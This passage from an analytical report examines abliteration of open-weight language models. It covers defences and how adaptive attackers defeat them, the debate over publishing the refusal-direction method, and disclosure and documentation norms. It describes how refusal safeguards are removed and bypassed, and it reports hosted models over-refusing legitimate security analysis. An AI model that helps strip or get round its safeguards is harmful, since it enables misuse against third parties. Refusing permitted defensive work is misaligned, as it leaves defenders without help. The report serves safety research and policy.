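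Some of INSEP's lead may come from the test setup. The other defences ran with their published default settings, and tuning improved most of those the team retried, by up to 0.32 on the combined score. One of the five attacks was also of a type used in INSEP's training but not in that of the other defences. These advantages probably don't explain the whole lead, because the best tuned alternative scored 0.76 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while INSEP scored 0.86 with default settings.

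### Attackers who adapt

The decoys lose most of their effect against an attacker who adapts. In Llama 3 8B, the worst-case attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 65%. A developer who had seen only the first figure would have thought the model almost immune. The best trained defence that Muhamed and colleagues compared did only slightly better than the decoys, at 58%.

This happens partly because the designer of a defence usually knows which attack will be used to test it. The training may then block that attack's way of finding a direction without making refusal itself much harder to remove. A real attacker has the finished model, can study it indefinitely, and needs only one method to work. Attackers have far less freedom with hosted models, because the company can notice repeated attempts and respond.

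The same weakness is easy to miss in average scores. In the table, LAT lowers average harm from 0.50 to 0.35, but under the most successful attack the harm score is 0.86, about the same as with no defence. An attacker who can try all five attacks will keep the best result, so LAT offers little or no protection against that person. When the team counted the most successful attack instead of the average, INSEP's combined score fell by only 7%, compared with an average fall of 36%.

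The defence in *INSEP* held against attackers who could tune their settings to the defended model, including when they used prompts absent from its training. This is encouraging, but *INSEP* did not test a fully adaptive attacker, who would optimise a new direction against the defended model. *INSEP* says its method makes attacks that estimate a direction harder but "is not an impossibility result against every attacker".

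Neither *INSEP* nor the decoy study covers attackers who fine-tune the model; both leave that threat to other defences. Russinovich cites evidence that those defences also fail when attackers adapt, and argues that any test of durability should derive the attack again from the defended model.

An imperfect defence can still be useful. Most people who want an altered model will use whatever is easy. The decoys cut the success rate of one automated tool from 88.7% to 18%, which might be enough to stop people with little skill or patience. The benefit could be short-lived, though, because once a skilled person works out how to beat a defence, they can build the method into a tool that others use without understanding it.

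Timing also limits these defences. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the original model, without the decoys. If the original is already public, an attacker can use it instead of the hardened version, so developers can protect future models this way but not the ones already in circulation.

### Changing what the attacker gets

A developer who expects refusal to fail can try to make the model less useful once it does. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, proposes training a model so that it gives false answers to hazardous questions if someone removes its refusals. Until then, the model refuses those questions and answers others as usual.

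He first checked that a model could learn to behave so differently before and after abliteration. He trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under simulated abliteration, rewarding it for writing a harmless marker phrase. On new prompts, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of responses before real abliteration and 99.98% after. When he trained the same phrase without the simulation, the pattern reversed, with 78.31% before abliteration and 0.14% after.

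He then replaced the marker with plausible answers about chemical and biological hazards in which one critical element was wrong. Seven of the eight models he tested met the targets he had set in advance. After abliteration, 51 to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in models without the defence. Nothing in the answers shows which ones are wrong, so anyone who wanted to act on them would have to check every detail.

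A more persistent attacker recovered a complete, usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts in the Qwen model, and for considerably more in some other models. A wrong answer about a dangerous substance can itself be dangerous, and Russinovich says that making sure the false answers are safe remains an open problem. The defence would also mislead people who removed refusal for legitimate reasons, unless the developer gave them another version.

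Developers can also filter the training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing refusal exposes less. OpenAI used this approach for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. WXXI News reports early research in which filtering out material on biological weapons made models less likely to give information that could be used for harm.

Ethayarajh doubts that filtering makes a model well behaved. He told the Financial Times that a model without the dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it maliciously. This is a drawback for a hosted model, which has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it. It matters less once someone has removed refusal, because the altered model would help even if it recognised the danger.

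Data filtering also has to happen before the main training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. It would be hard to apply to subjects such as programming, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Someone who has the missing material can also supply it to the model, so filtering mainly hinders people who rely on the model for knowledge they lack. Its strength against an adaptive attacker depends on how much effort it takes to restore the missing knowledge, which a lower rate of harmful answers doesn't measure.

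### The case for models that don't refuse

Security testers have practical reasons to want fewer refusals, since they need to reproduce attacks to defend against them and a hosted model may be unable to distinguish testers from attackers. Hugging Face had this problem after a cyberattack on its systems in 2026. When its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis within hours.

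The incident is good evidence that over-refusal can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence for abliteration, because nothing in the account suggests that anyone had altered the model Hugging Face used. Some security companies told reporters that altered models help with advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for it.

Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, warns about these models but accepts that they can help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, says police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Researchers who study refusal also need models without it for comparison, as in the experiments described so far.

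Other supporters argue from freedom. The developer of the removal tool told NPR that AI models are tools for retrieving and processing information, like search engines, and that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable. He thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. People can share his concern about concentrated power without agreeing that every refusal should be removed, because while some refusals reflect one company's taste, others concern acts that are crimes almost everywhere.

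Hunter finds the encouragement an abliterated model might give its user more troubling than the information it provides. He describes such models responding with cheerful enthusiasm to the idea of building a bomb, and fears what this could do to someone with no other social contact. Comparing these models to search engines leaves out this risk, because a search engine doesn't praise its user's plans. His concern so far rests on demonstrations, not on a study of people who used the models.

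Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks of altered models outweigh the benefits, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Arditi, whose 2024 study underlies much of this work, has called for something between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. 何 reports that Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. This would give security testers much of what they want, since they mostly need help with a particular kind of task, but it would not satisfy people who object to developers setting any limits.

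### What platforms and lawmakers propose

According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which the British government commissioned, recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release, and notes that hosting platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. The report also acknowledges that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* adds that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, and that the report recommends that societies prepare for some harm, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

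Meta already assesses its open models before release, according to a person close to the company who spoke to the Financial Times. It withholds any version it considers a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce the danger enough. Such an assessment is adequate only if the testers remove refusal first.

Hugging Face prohibits models intended to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse, and the company can remove content or suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the rules. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader, advertised as unrestricted, stayed up.

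This suggests that a model's stated purpose matters more than its lack of refusals. Such a rule spares researchers who share altered models for study, but an uploader can avoid it by leaving the purpose out of the description. GitHub has a similar rule for shared software. It bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that could be used to develop them, because it considers such code educational and useful to security workers.

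Takedowns may also move models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that in 2025, after another platform, Civitai, banned image models that imitated real people, users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The case didn't involve refusal, but language models are just as easy to copy. A ban can still make altered models harder for casual users to find, especially if several large platforms adopt it.

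The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities such as testing open-weight models for worst-case misuse, partly by deliberately retraining them, and developing reliable ways to make a model unlearn dangerous abilities. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

American lawmakers have shown interest but have focused on other parts of the problem. In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by how easy the models were to get. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation by 1 December. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents,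 along with audits and disclosure when companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

These requirements apply to companies that develop AI, and none is aimed at people who alter a model after its release. A group of business leaders has also proposed letting the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For an open-weight model, the government would have to act before the developer published the weights.

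## Whether such findings should be published

When Arditi and colleagues published their paper in 2024, they knew that others could use it to remove refusal. They defend publication in their ethics section, arguing that fine-tuning could already remove refusal from open-weight models and that the new method made this only marginally easier. They also argue that the models of the time posed limited risk, and that developers and policymakers would make better decisions if they knew how fragile the safeguards were.

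*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the preview published two months before the full paper, claimed that disclosing the method introduced no new risk. The full paper conceded that disclosure made misuse slightly easier. This is more accurate, but later events suggest that it was still an understatement.

### How the four arguments have held up

The claim about fine-tuning was true. By early 2024, other researchers had cheaply undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on malicious examples. The preview adds that the base models behind all the chat models it tested were also public and had never had safety training. But a base model is a poor substitute for an altered chat model, because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions either. The preview also describes earlier attempts at steering, none of which had got past refusal in free text, so this way of making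 a model that didn't refuse was new, even though people could already get such a model by other means.

The claim that the method made removal only marginally easier is harder to defend. The paper estimates that altering a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. Fine-tuning was already cheap, but it required a set of malicious examples and some skill in training models. If effort was the main obstacle, a much easier method could matter a lot, even though the result was not new.

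Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, came to a similar view. In a later comment on the preview, he recalls thinking that publication was "clearly fine" because anyone who cared enough could fine-tune a model, and one such person could supply everyone else. He now writes, "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" He attributes the demand to the method's low cost and ease, and to the libraries and tutorials other people made for it.

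Nanda still believes that altered models would have been almost as available without the paper. He gives no evidence for this, and as the paper's supervisor he has a stake in the answer. His admission about demand is more persuasive because it counts against his earlier judgement.

The argument that models posed limited risk applied only to the models of 2024, but people can still try a published method on later ones. Open-weight models have since become much more capable, and at least one can sometimes write working attacks on known browser flaws.

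But this gives researchers a reason to publish early. If a weakness exists, developers are better off learning about it while an altered model can do little damage. The preview expressed hope that its result would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models. An early warning is only useful if people act on it, and Nanda says he doesn't know whether greater awareness led to any change. Developers have kept releasing more capable models whose refusals are easy to remove, so the warning seems to have had little effect on releases.

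It had much more effect on research. Nanda reports more than 400 citations and says the paper inspired at least some work in all the leading AI laboratories. It also gave researchers a new way to test safety training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) examines which parts of a small model's safety training survive abliteration, at successive stages of a programme that builds safety into initial training. The researchers gave 20 systems, original and abliterated, 100 prompts, some harmful and some harmless.

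The defences built on the finding are a less straightforward benefit, because a defence against abliteration partly offsets a risk that publication may have increased. It is a net gain if attackers would have found the method anyway, or if the work also helps protect models against other attacks. So far the gain looks modest, because the defences either weaken against attackers who adapt or have not yet been tested against a fully adaptive one.

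### Why popularity is a poor measure of harm

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew roughly tenfold between 2024 and May 2026. It is tempting to treat this growth as the harm that publication did, but that harm is a difference between two quantities:

harm caused by publication = harm with publication − harm without it

We can observe only the first quantity, and only in part. Suppose that 1,000 people use abliterated models and 20 of them do harm with one. If 15 of those 20 would have done the same harm with a fine-tuned model anyway, publication accounts for five cases. If the number of users then grows to 10,000, but all the new users want only to write fiction or test their own software, publication still accounts for five cases. Harm could also grow much faster than the number of users, since one new user with a dangerous plan could do more damage than thousands of others.

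The number of abliterated models would also have grown for reasons unrelated to the paper, because developers released more open-weight models and more people learned to run them. Abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways. That could mean the method created new demand, or that people who would have fine-tuned a model switched to an easier method. Data on how quickly models fine-tuned not to refuse were spreading before April 2024, and whether their growth then slowed, would help to distinguish these explanations.

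Nanda originally argued that one determined person can supply everyone. If this is right, the first altered copy of a model matters most and later copies add little, so the total number of copies exaggerates the effect of publication. But new models appear every few weeks, and each needs altering separately. An easy method shortens the time between a model's release and its first altered copy, and a count of copies doesn't measure that effect.

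### Whether it matters that removal was already possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The types he distinguishes include idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without details, and data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. They also include attention hazards, where the danger comes from drawing attention to information that may already be public.

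The finding that refusal depends on a removable direction is an idea hazard, and working code is closer to a data hazard. The 2024 argument addresses the attention hazard least. Papers on removing refusal by fine-tuning were already public, but they had not produced the same enthusiasm. Nanda thinks that a compelling application was a large part of why people became interested. The application that drew interest to the field probably also drew attention to the removal of refusal. Still, calling something an information hazard only identifies a risk, without establishing how large it is or whether the benefits outweigh it.

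Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare the two. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI withheld for several months in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the vendor and then tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that disclosure works well for software because programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically.

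In some fields, a published flaw can't be fixed with a software update. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Released model weights are more like these locks than like software that updates itself, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies. Disclosure is more useful for protecting hosted models, because the company can still change their safeguards.

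Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge without publication. Attackers were fairly likely to have learned of the refusal direction anyway. Researchers already used differences in means to find directions for other concepts, and Nanda says he considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. He describes removing refusal as Arditi's fallback idea after the search for a refusal circuit.

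However, they think researchers should disregard the chance that another team will publish the same thing, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They apply the same rule to the argument that a paper adds only a little to published work.

Papers that each make it somewhat easier to remove refusal can together make it much easier. Suppose removal takes 100 hours of work, and each of ten papers reduces the remaining work by 30%. Removal then takes about 2.8 hours (100 × 0.7¹⁰). Every team can truthfully say that removal was already possible and that its own contribution was small, but if that excuses each team, nobody is responsible for the combined effect.

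The rule is less convincing when the rest of the field won't follow it. If another team is certain to publish next month, a team that holds back gives up the credit and delays the method by only a month. Hobbyists also did much of the later work on abliteration, and academic norms have little influence on them. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can partly account for this, because it includes discoveries that potential attackers would make themselves.

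Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse overall in a significant fraction of cases. Publishing the refusal direction seems to be one of them for open-weight models, since the method is easy to apply and good defences are scarce. But their framework deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security, including scientific progress. Nanda believes that the refusal-direction paper's effect on the research field outweighs all its other effects. Someone could accept both this view and the conclusion about misuse, and still favour publication.

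### Who bears the risk

Comparing total benefits and harms can hide that they fall on different people. The Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 ethics guidance for computer research, recommends that researchers identify everyone their work might affect. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing probable benefits against probable harms), justice (distributing both fairly), and respect for law and the public interest.

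The 2024 paper brought its writers recognition and gave other researchers a useful method. Someone who loses money to a scam written with an altered model gets neither benefit and never agreed to the risk. Under the principle of justice, it isn't enough for the total benefits to outweigh the total harms. The principle doesn't rule out publication, but it gives researchers a stronger duty to leave out whatever mostly helps people who intend harm. Respect for the public interest, which includes being open about research, favours telling people how weak the safeguards are.

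The people who decide whether a paper is too risky to publish are usually researchers whose careers would benefit from publishing it. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, cite the Menlo Report's warning that the most ethical choice may conflict with one's own interests. They examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that 41 did not discuss ethics. By that standard, Arditi and his co-authors did well to set out their reasons for publishing, which lets others check them.

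Rights and duties matter more directly in the dilemmas that Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) devised in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. In one, researchers find a flaw in a medical device implanted in many patients, and nobody can fix it because the manufacturer has gone out of business. George Washington University's *Furthering the Discussion Around Ethics in Computer Security Through Philosophy* adds the condition that there is no chance of anyone exploiting the flaw, so the only harm from disclosure is to patients who learn about it.

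A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could favour silence because disclosure would distress patients for no practical gain. Patients' right to know what is in their own bodies could lead a deontologist, who judges actions by duties and rights, to favour disclosure instead.

Refusal in released models has a weakness with no fix, and people exploit it. A consequentialist therefore has to estimate how much additional misuse publication would cause, which depends heavily on what attackers could already do. If fine-tuning already gave them nearly everything they wanted, publishing the new method added little harm.

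A strict deontologist would say that if it is wrong to help someone remove a safeguard in order to hurt people, it remains wrong when somebody else would have helped. But the public has a claim to know how little refusal protects them when a company releases a powerful model. Researchers can satisfy that claim by reporting the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. So a duty-based view may favour publishing the finding but not the code, while a consequentialist who thinks attackers could already remove refusal by fine-tuning might see little harm in publishing either.

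A company researcher reviewing an anonymous manuscript may learn of a severe flaw in the company's own software. Telling the company would protect its users but break the confidentiality of peer review. A reviewer employed by Meta or Google could have faced a similar choice over the refusal paper, although a warning would have helped only with future models. Lent and colleagues point out that authors can sometimes spare a reviewer this choice by contacting the company first.

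A third case shows that declining to do research can also do harm. After a breach at a company that makes AI hiring software, researchers could study the leaked data for evidence of unfair bias, or leave it alone to respect the privacy of the people in it. If they leave it alone, any bias may continue. Similarly, if nobody had studied how easily refusal can be removed, companies might have trusted it more.

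Kohno, Acar and Loh say they were not arguing for any one view of ethics. Their dilemmas are most useful before a team publishes, when it can still change what it releases. A team that looks for an ethical framework only after publishing will probably find one that justifies what it did.

### The finding, the method, the code and the model

Researchers can publish a result in several forms, and each helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. More practical material extends this zone to less skilled people.

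Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model without refusals, and only one method can produce such a model. Twenty of these people could work out the method without help. The table continues the example with invented numbers.

| What researchers publish | People able to misuse an altered model | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | – |
| The finding that refusal is easy to remove | 40 | 20 |
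| The method as well | 150 | 110 |
| Working code as well | 500 | 350 |
| An altered model as well | 900 | 400 |

Each step of publication adds less risk than it would if there were no other way to remove refusal. The benefits are also distributed differently from the risks, because defenders get most of what they need from the finding and the method.

The case for publishing the finding alone was strong. Developers can learn from it that they shouldn't rely on refusal to protect released weights, and that they should test a model's dangerous abilities with refusal removed. It also gives attackers a hint about where to look, but this helped them little in 2024, when they could already remove refusal by fine-tuning.

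If the method had not been published, however, other researchers would have had to take the finding on trust. They could not have discovered that several directions can control refusal, that models represent harmfulness separately, or that steering is less reliable in reasoning models. Secrecy can also give people a false sense of security. Lent and colleagues explain that most computer-security researchers reject secrecy as a defence for this reason, and because secrets are hard to keep.

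Other people often rediscover what researchers withhold. While OpenAI was holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Their success is good evidence that OpenAI could not have stopped capable people from building such a model for long, but it doesn't show that the delay was useless. Many people who can't build a model can use one, and they got access because the students released theirs. A delay can also help if defenders use the time to prepare.

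Withholding the method for finding the refusal direction would probably have delayed others only briefly. It was simple and close to existing work, and a skilled researcher who knew the finding might soon have reconstructed it. Withholding it would also have deprived the field of a great deal of scrutiny. Publishing the method was therefore reasonable, but the decision needed a better defence than the claim that it added no new risk.

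Publishing working code is harder to justify. Lent and colleagues criticize the 36% of papers in their survey that came without usable code, arguing that busy defenders must then rebuild the attacks themselves. They cite the security company Rapid7, which reported that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That is a good reason to help defenders quickly when they have something they can fix. But developers can't fix model weights that people have already downloaded, so in that case the speed of attackers is a reason for caution about releasing code.

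Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to be most useful to less capable attackers, because experts can reconstruct it from a paper. This seems especially true of a method as simple as abliteration. Publishing code would save other researchers time and help them find mistakes, but it would also let casual users apply the method with little skill. The 2024 preview included a working demonstration. Nobody knows how much it contributed, but Nanda's comment about libraries and tutorials suggests that convenience matters.

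Releasing an altered model adds the least for most researchers, who can use the method to make their own. It may help a team that has little computing power or needs to check an exact result. It also spares everyone else the work of altering the model themselves. Another altered copy of an old model changes little when dozens are already available, but the first altered copy of a capable new model could give many people a model they couldn't have made themselves. A team that keeps its copy private can still share it later if a good reason arises, but it can't recall the copy once people have downloaded it.

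Papers about defences need similar thought. Some researchers in the survey by Lent and colleagues claimed that their defences were impossible to misuse, while others acknowledged that attackers might study a defence to get around it. The second group's concern applies to decoy directions, which lose most of their effect once an attacker adapts to them. But if the designers had kept the decoys secret, outsiders could not have tested them this way, and developers might have trusted the much better results against the standard attack.

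## How to document and share an experiment

A team that decides to publish its work on refusal also has to decide what to write down, whom to warn and which files to share. Surveys of related fields suggest that researchers often neglect all three.

### What researchers report now

Lent and colleagues found their 80 papers on the security of language technology by searching the ACL Anthology, an online library of language-processing research, for "security" alongside the names of common attacks. Sixty of the papers were from 2019 to 2023 and 20 were from 2024. The team checked each paper for a discussion of ethics, a mention of misuse, contact with a vendor and working code.

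Only 37% of the papers mentioned that someone might misuse the work, and none discussed dual use as a separate topic. None reported coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. This is partly because many teams tested old models, or small ones they had trained themselves, which left little to fix. But the papers that tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either. Some of these teams may have contacted the company without reporting it, which the survey could not detect.

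*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. Of these papers, 31 (57%) recognised that others could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Far more (91%) described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in a sealed-off environment. Those precautions protect the laboratory and its surroundings, but they don't stop people who download the agent later from misusing it, and half of the teams released their code or attack prompts.

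The 15% depends on a strict definition. Happe and Cito counted a paper only if its authors disclosed a flaw, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defensive advice specific to language models. If general security advice counts too, the figure rises to 33%. Their most generous reading, which treats every unexplained absence of code as a precaution, gives 70%. This is probably too high, since researchers have many other reasons for not releasing code.

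Nine of the papers described getting past a language model's refusals so that the agent would work, and none reported telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers now see such bypasses as a by-product too ordinary to mention. People who steer refusal could easily fall into the same habit, because they often turn refusal off only as a step towards some other result.

Researchers also leave out basic technical details. For *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), 15 researchers checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine methodological faults, with two people reading each paper independently. Every paper had at least one fault, and the authors had acknowledged only 15.7% of the faults found. The most common was failing to identify the model. In 53 papers the description was too vague to tell which version the team had used, and in another nine it was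 too vague for part of the work. None of these 62 papers mentioned the problem.

Evertz and colleagues then tested how much the missing details matter. They instructed models to keep a secret and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it from each one. An uncompressed copy of CodeLlama 7B revealed the secret in 18% of attempts, while a copy compressed to two bits per weight revealed it in 70%. With four-bit copies of Llama 2 7B, the rate was 4% for a copy from one source and 30% for a copy from another. A reader who knows only that a study used "Llama 2 7B" could misjudge how often the model reveals the secret by a factor of seven. Keeping a secret differs from refusing harmful requests, but the two are similar enough that steering studies should report how their models were compressed.

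### Telling the developer first

In software security, the researcher and the vendor usually agree on a timetable for disclosing a flaw, and the details become public once users can protect themselves. This suits hosted models fairly well. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, who found a way to extract part of a commercial language model. Carlini's team told OpenAI first and published after the company had reduced the risk.

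*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) had already described the reporting of AI harms as largely ad hoc, and proposed a separate process for flaws in AI systems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. A model that wrongly refuses or wrongly complies may well have a flaw of this kind.

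Before testing a hosted model, a researcher should read the company's policy. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) compares AI vendors' policies on points that make a useful checklist, including which flaws are eligible for a report, which actions the company prohibits, what researchers may disclose, and whether there is a safe harbour (a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith).

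Outsiders can't steer a hosted model, so researchers studying refusal directions usually have no flaw in a hosted service to report. The main exception is when an attack they develop on an open-weight model also works on a hosted one. They should then warn the hosting company before publishing, because the company can act on the warning.

Notifying the developer achieves less when the flaw is in weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can still consider the flaw when training the next model, or add a warning to the documentation, and other companies that host the model can add a separate filter. The developer may also notice a mistake in the study, such as the wrong chat template, so it is worth sending a draft even when nobody can fix the flaw.

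Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a very large image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took the dataset offline, but that did not change the models others had already trained on it. Disclosure at least let the developers of those models make an informed decision about whether to retrain them or accept the risk.

The same team recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. For open-weight models, it asks researchers to do their best to reach the developer or the hosting platform, by email if there is no formal channel. How long to wait should depend on what the recipient can do with the time. Two months could help a developer about to release a successor, but makes little difference if the weakness has been public since 2024.

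Disclosure is also harder for large studies, because someone has to write each report and answer questions about it. Grouping models by developer reduces the number of reports. The 13 chat models in the 2024 refusal study came from four developers, so four reports might have covered them all.

### What conferences require

In 2026, six leading security conferences can reject papers that do not meet their ethics rules. Happe and Cito compared the rules and found that USENIX Security requires the most. Every paper submitted there needs a titled ethics section that identifies who the work could affect and weighs the harms against the benefits. Authors must explain their decision to go ahead and list either their mitigations or the risks that remain. Where relevant, they must also cover misuse, ethics board review and vulnerability disclosure.

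The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section in every paper, but it requires most of the section's contents only in certain cases. The EuroS&P and AsiaCCS conferences give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

Most of the 54 papers on offensive agents would have failed the new rules. Only 37% had a titled ethics section, and only four papers weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Most of the papers predate the rules, so these figures are a baseline for judging later work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. They cite an audit of broader-impact statements at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where the norm alone did not make authors deal with harm.

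Lent and colleagues also examined a published checklist for language-processing research, with questions about whether anyone could use the work for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. For security research the answer is nearly always yes, so the questions do little to distinguish careful studies from careless ones. More useful questions for a paper on refusal would be what someone could do with the released files that they couldn't do before, and what the team did about it.

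### What to write down

The record should begin with the experiment's purpose, because the purpose determines what the team needs to build. A team that wants to strengthen refusal may have no reason to make a model that never refuses. Lent and colleagues recommend designing a study to limit harm from the start. They describe a study on recovering private data from a model, in which the researchers planted invented personal details in the training data and tried to recover those, so no real person's details were at risk.

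Refusal researchers can sometimes use a harmless stand-in, such as a biscuit recipe that the model has been told to withhold. Refusals that follow an instruction may work differently from those that come from safety training, so a stand-in is better for testing software and scoring rules than for drawing conclusions about safety refusals.

The description of the model should include its exact version, where and when the team downloaded it, the numerical precision of its weights, the chat template and how it selects tokens. It should also include the licence, which may limit what the team can alter or publish. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models. The developers could have declined publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none declined.

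The team should report which prompt sets and versions it used, and which prompts it used to estimate the direction, choose the settings and run the final test. It should also say how it removed near-copies and whether the model could have seen the test prompts in training. Evertz and colleagues judged that 65% of the papers they reviewed had, or probably had, a problem of this kind. In one of their experiments, adding a fifth of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data raised its F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by about 0.08 to 0.11. XSTest has been public since 2023, so a team that relies on it should add some newly written prompts as a check.

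A study should describe the judge as fully as the model under test. Evertz and colleagues gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 the same task of identifying hateful posts, and they found 82%, 41% and 62% of them. A steering study that names its judge only as "GPT-4" therefore leaves a large part of the measurement unexplained. It should give the judge's version, instructions, and error rates on steered and unsteered responses, and say who checked those error rates.

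Researchers should report the results for controls, system prompts and side effects, even when those results are dull. "We also tested random directions" leaves out how many there were and how much their effects varied. If steering lowered a mathematics score by three points, researchers should report the drop beside the gain in refusal, where someone considering the method will see it.

Failed runs are the easiest results to leave out of a report. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that do nothing, and tests each at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one setting will appear to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who learns only about the setting that appeared to work can't account for the other 19.

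Failures can also favour one model over another. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one language model to challenge the safeguards of three others. In three rounds, all in conversations with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the challenger refused to write a prompt, so no test took place. Without a record of these missed rounds, Gemini would have looked more resistant than the evidence justified.

Finally, a paper should say who reviewed the risks, when, and what changed as a result. A review done after the experiments can affect only publication. Happe and Cito also want authors to consider how better models would change their risk assessment. Only two of the 54 papers they examined said that future models would make the work easier to misuse.

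### What to release, and to whom

Sharing everything makes a study easiest to check, but researchers can also share only parts of it. The table gives a starting point for steering research. The risk of sharing each item depends on the model and on what is already public.

| Material | Usual access | What it lets other researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall results, scoring rules and the names of published prompts | Public | Repeat the measurement on another model |
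| A label for each prompt, without the response | Usually public | Run paired tests and look for uneven effects |
| Responses to harmful prompts | Controlled | Score the same text with another judge |
| Refusal directions and steering code | Controlled if they would make misuse of the model much easier | Repeat the intervention exactly |
| Altered models | No release if the added risk outweighs the value | Save the work of altering the model |

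Sharing response labels without the responses themselves is particularly worthwhile because it lets others see which outcomes changed under steering and reveals much less than the responses would. Sharing a refusal direction needs more care, even if it comes from a study meant to strengthen refusal, because someone could subtract it to weaken refusal.

MLCommons has become more open about its jailbreak benchmark. In its account of version 0.5, MLCommons said it kept the attacks private and the models' results anonymous. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues name the eight models and publish each one's overall grade and the difference between its safety on ordinary prompts and under attack. They report results for each hazard, such as weapons or privacy, only as averages across all the models, so readers can't look up which model is weakest on weapons.

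The team also publishes its scoring rules and the evaluator's error rates. As with the attacks, only authorised auditors and researchers have access to the code and some details of the evaluator, including its prompts and thresholds.

Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible. For each item, they considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm, and asked whether attackers lack the information or are held back by something else, such as a lack of materials. Before publication, they sent preliminary results and the disclosure plan to outside experts.

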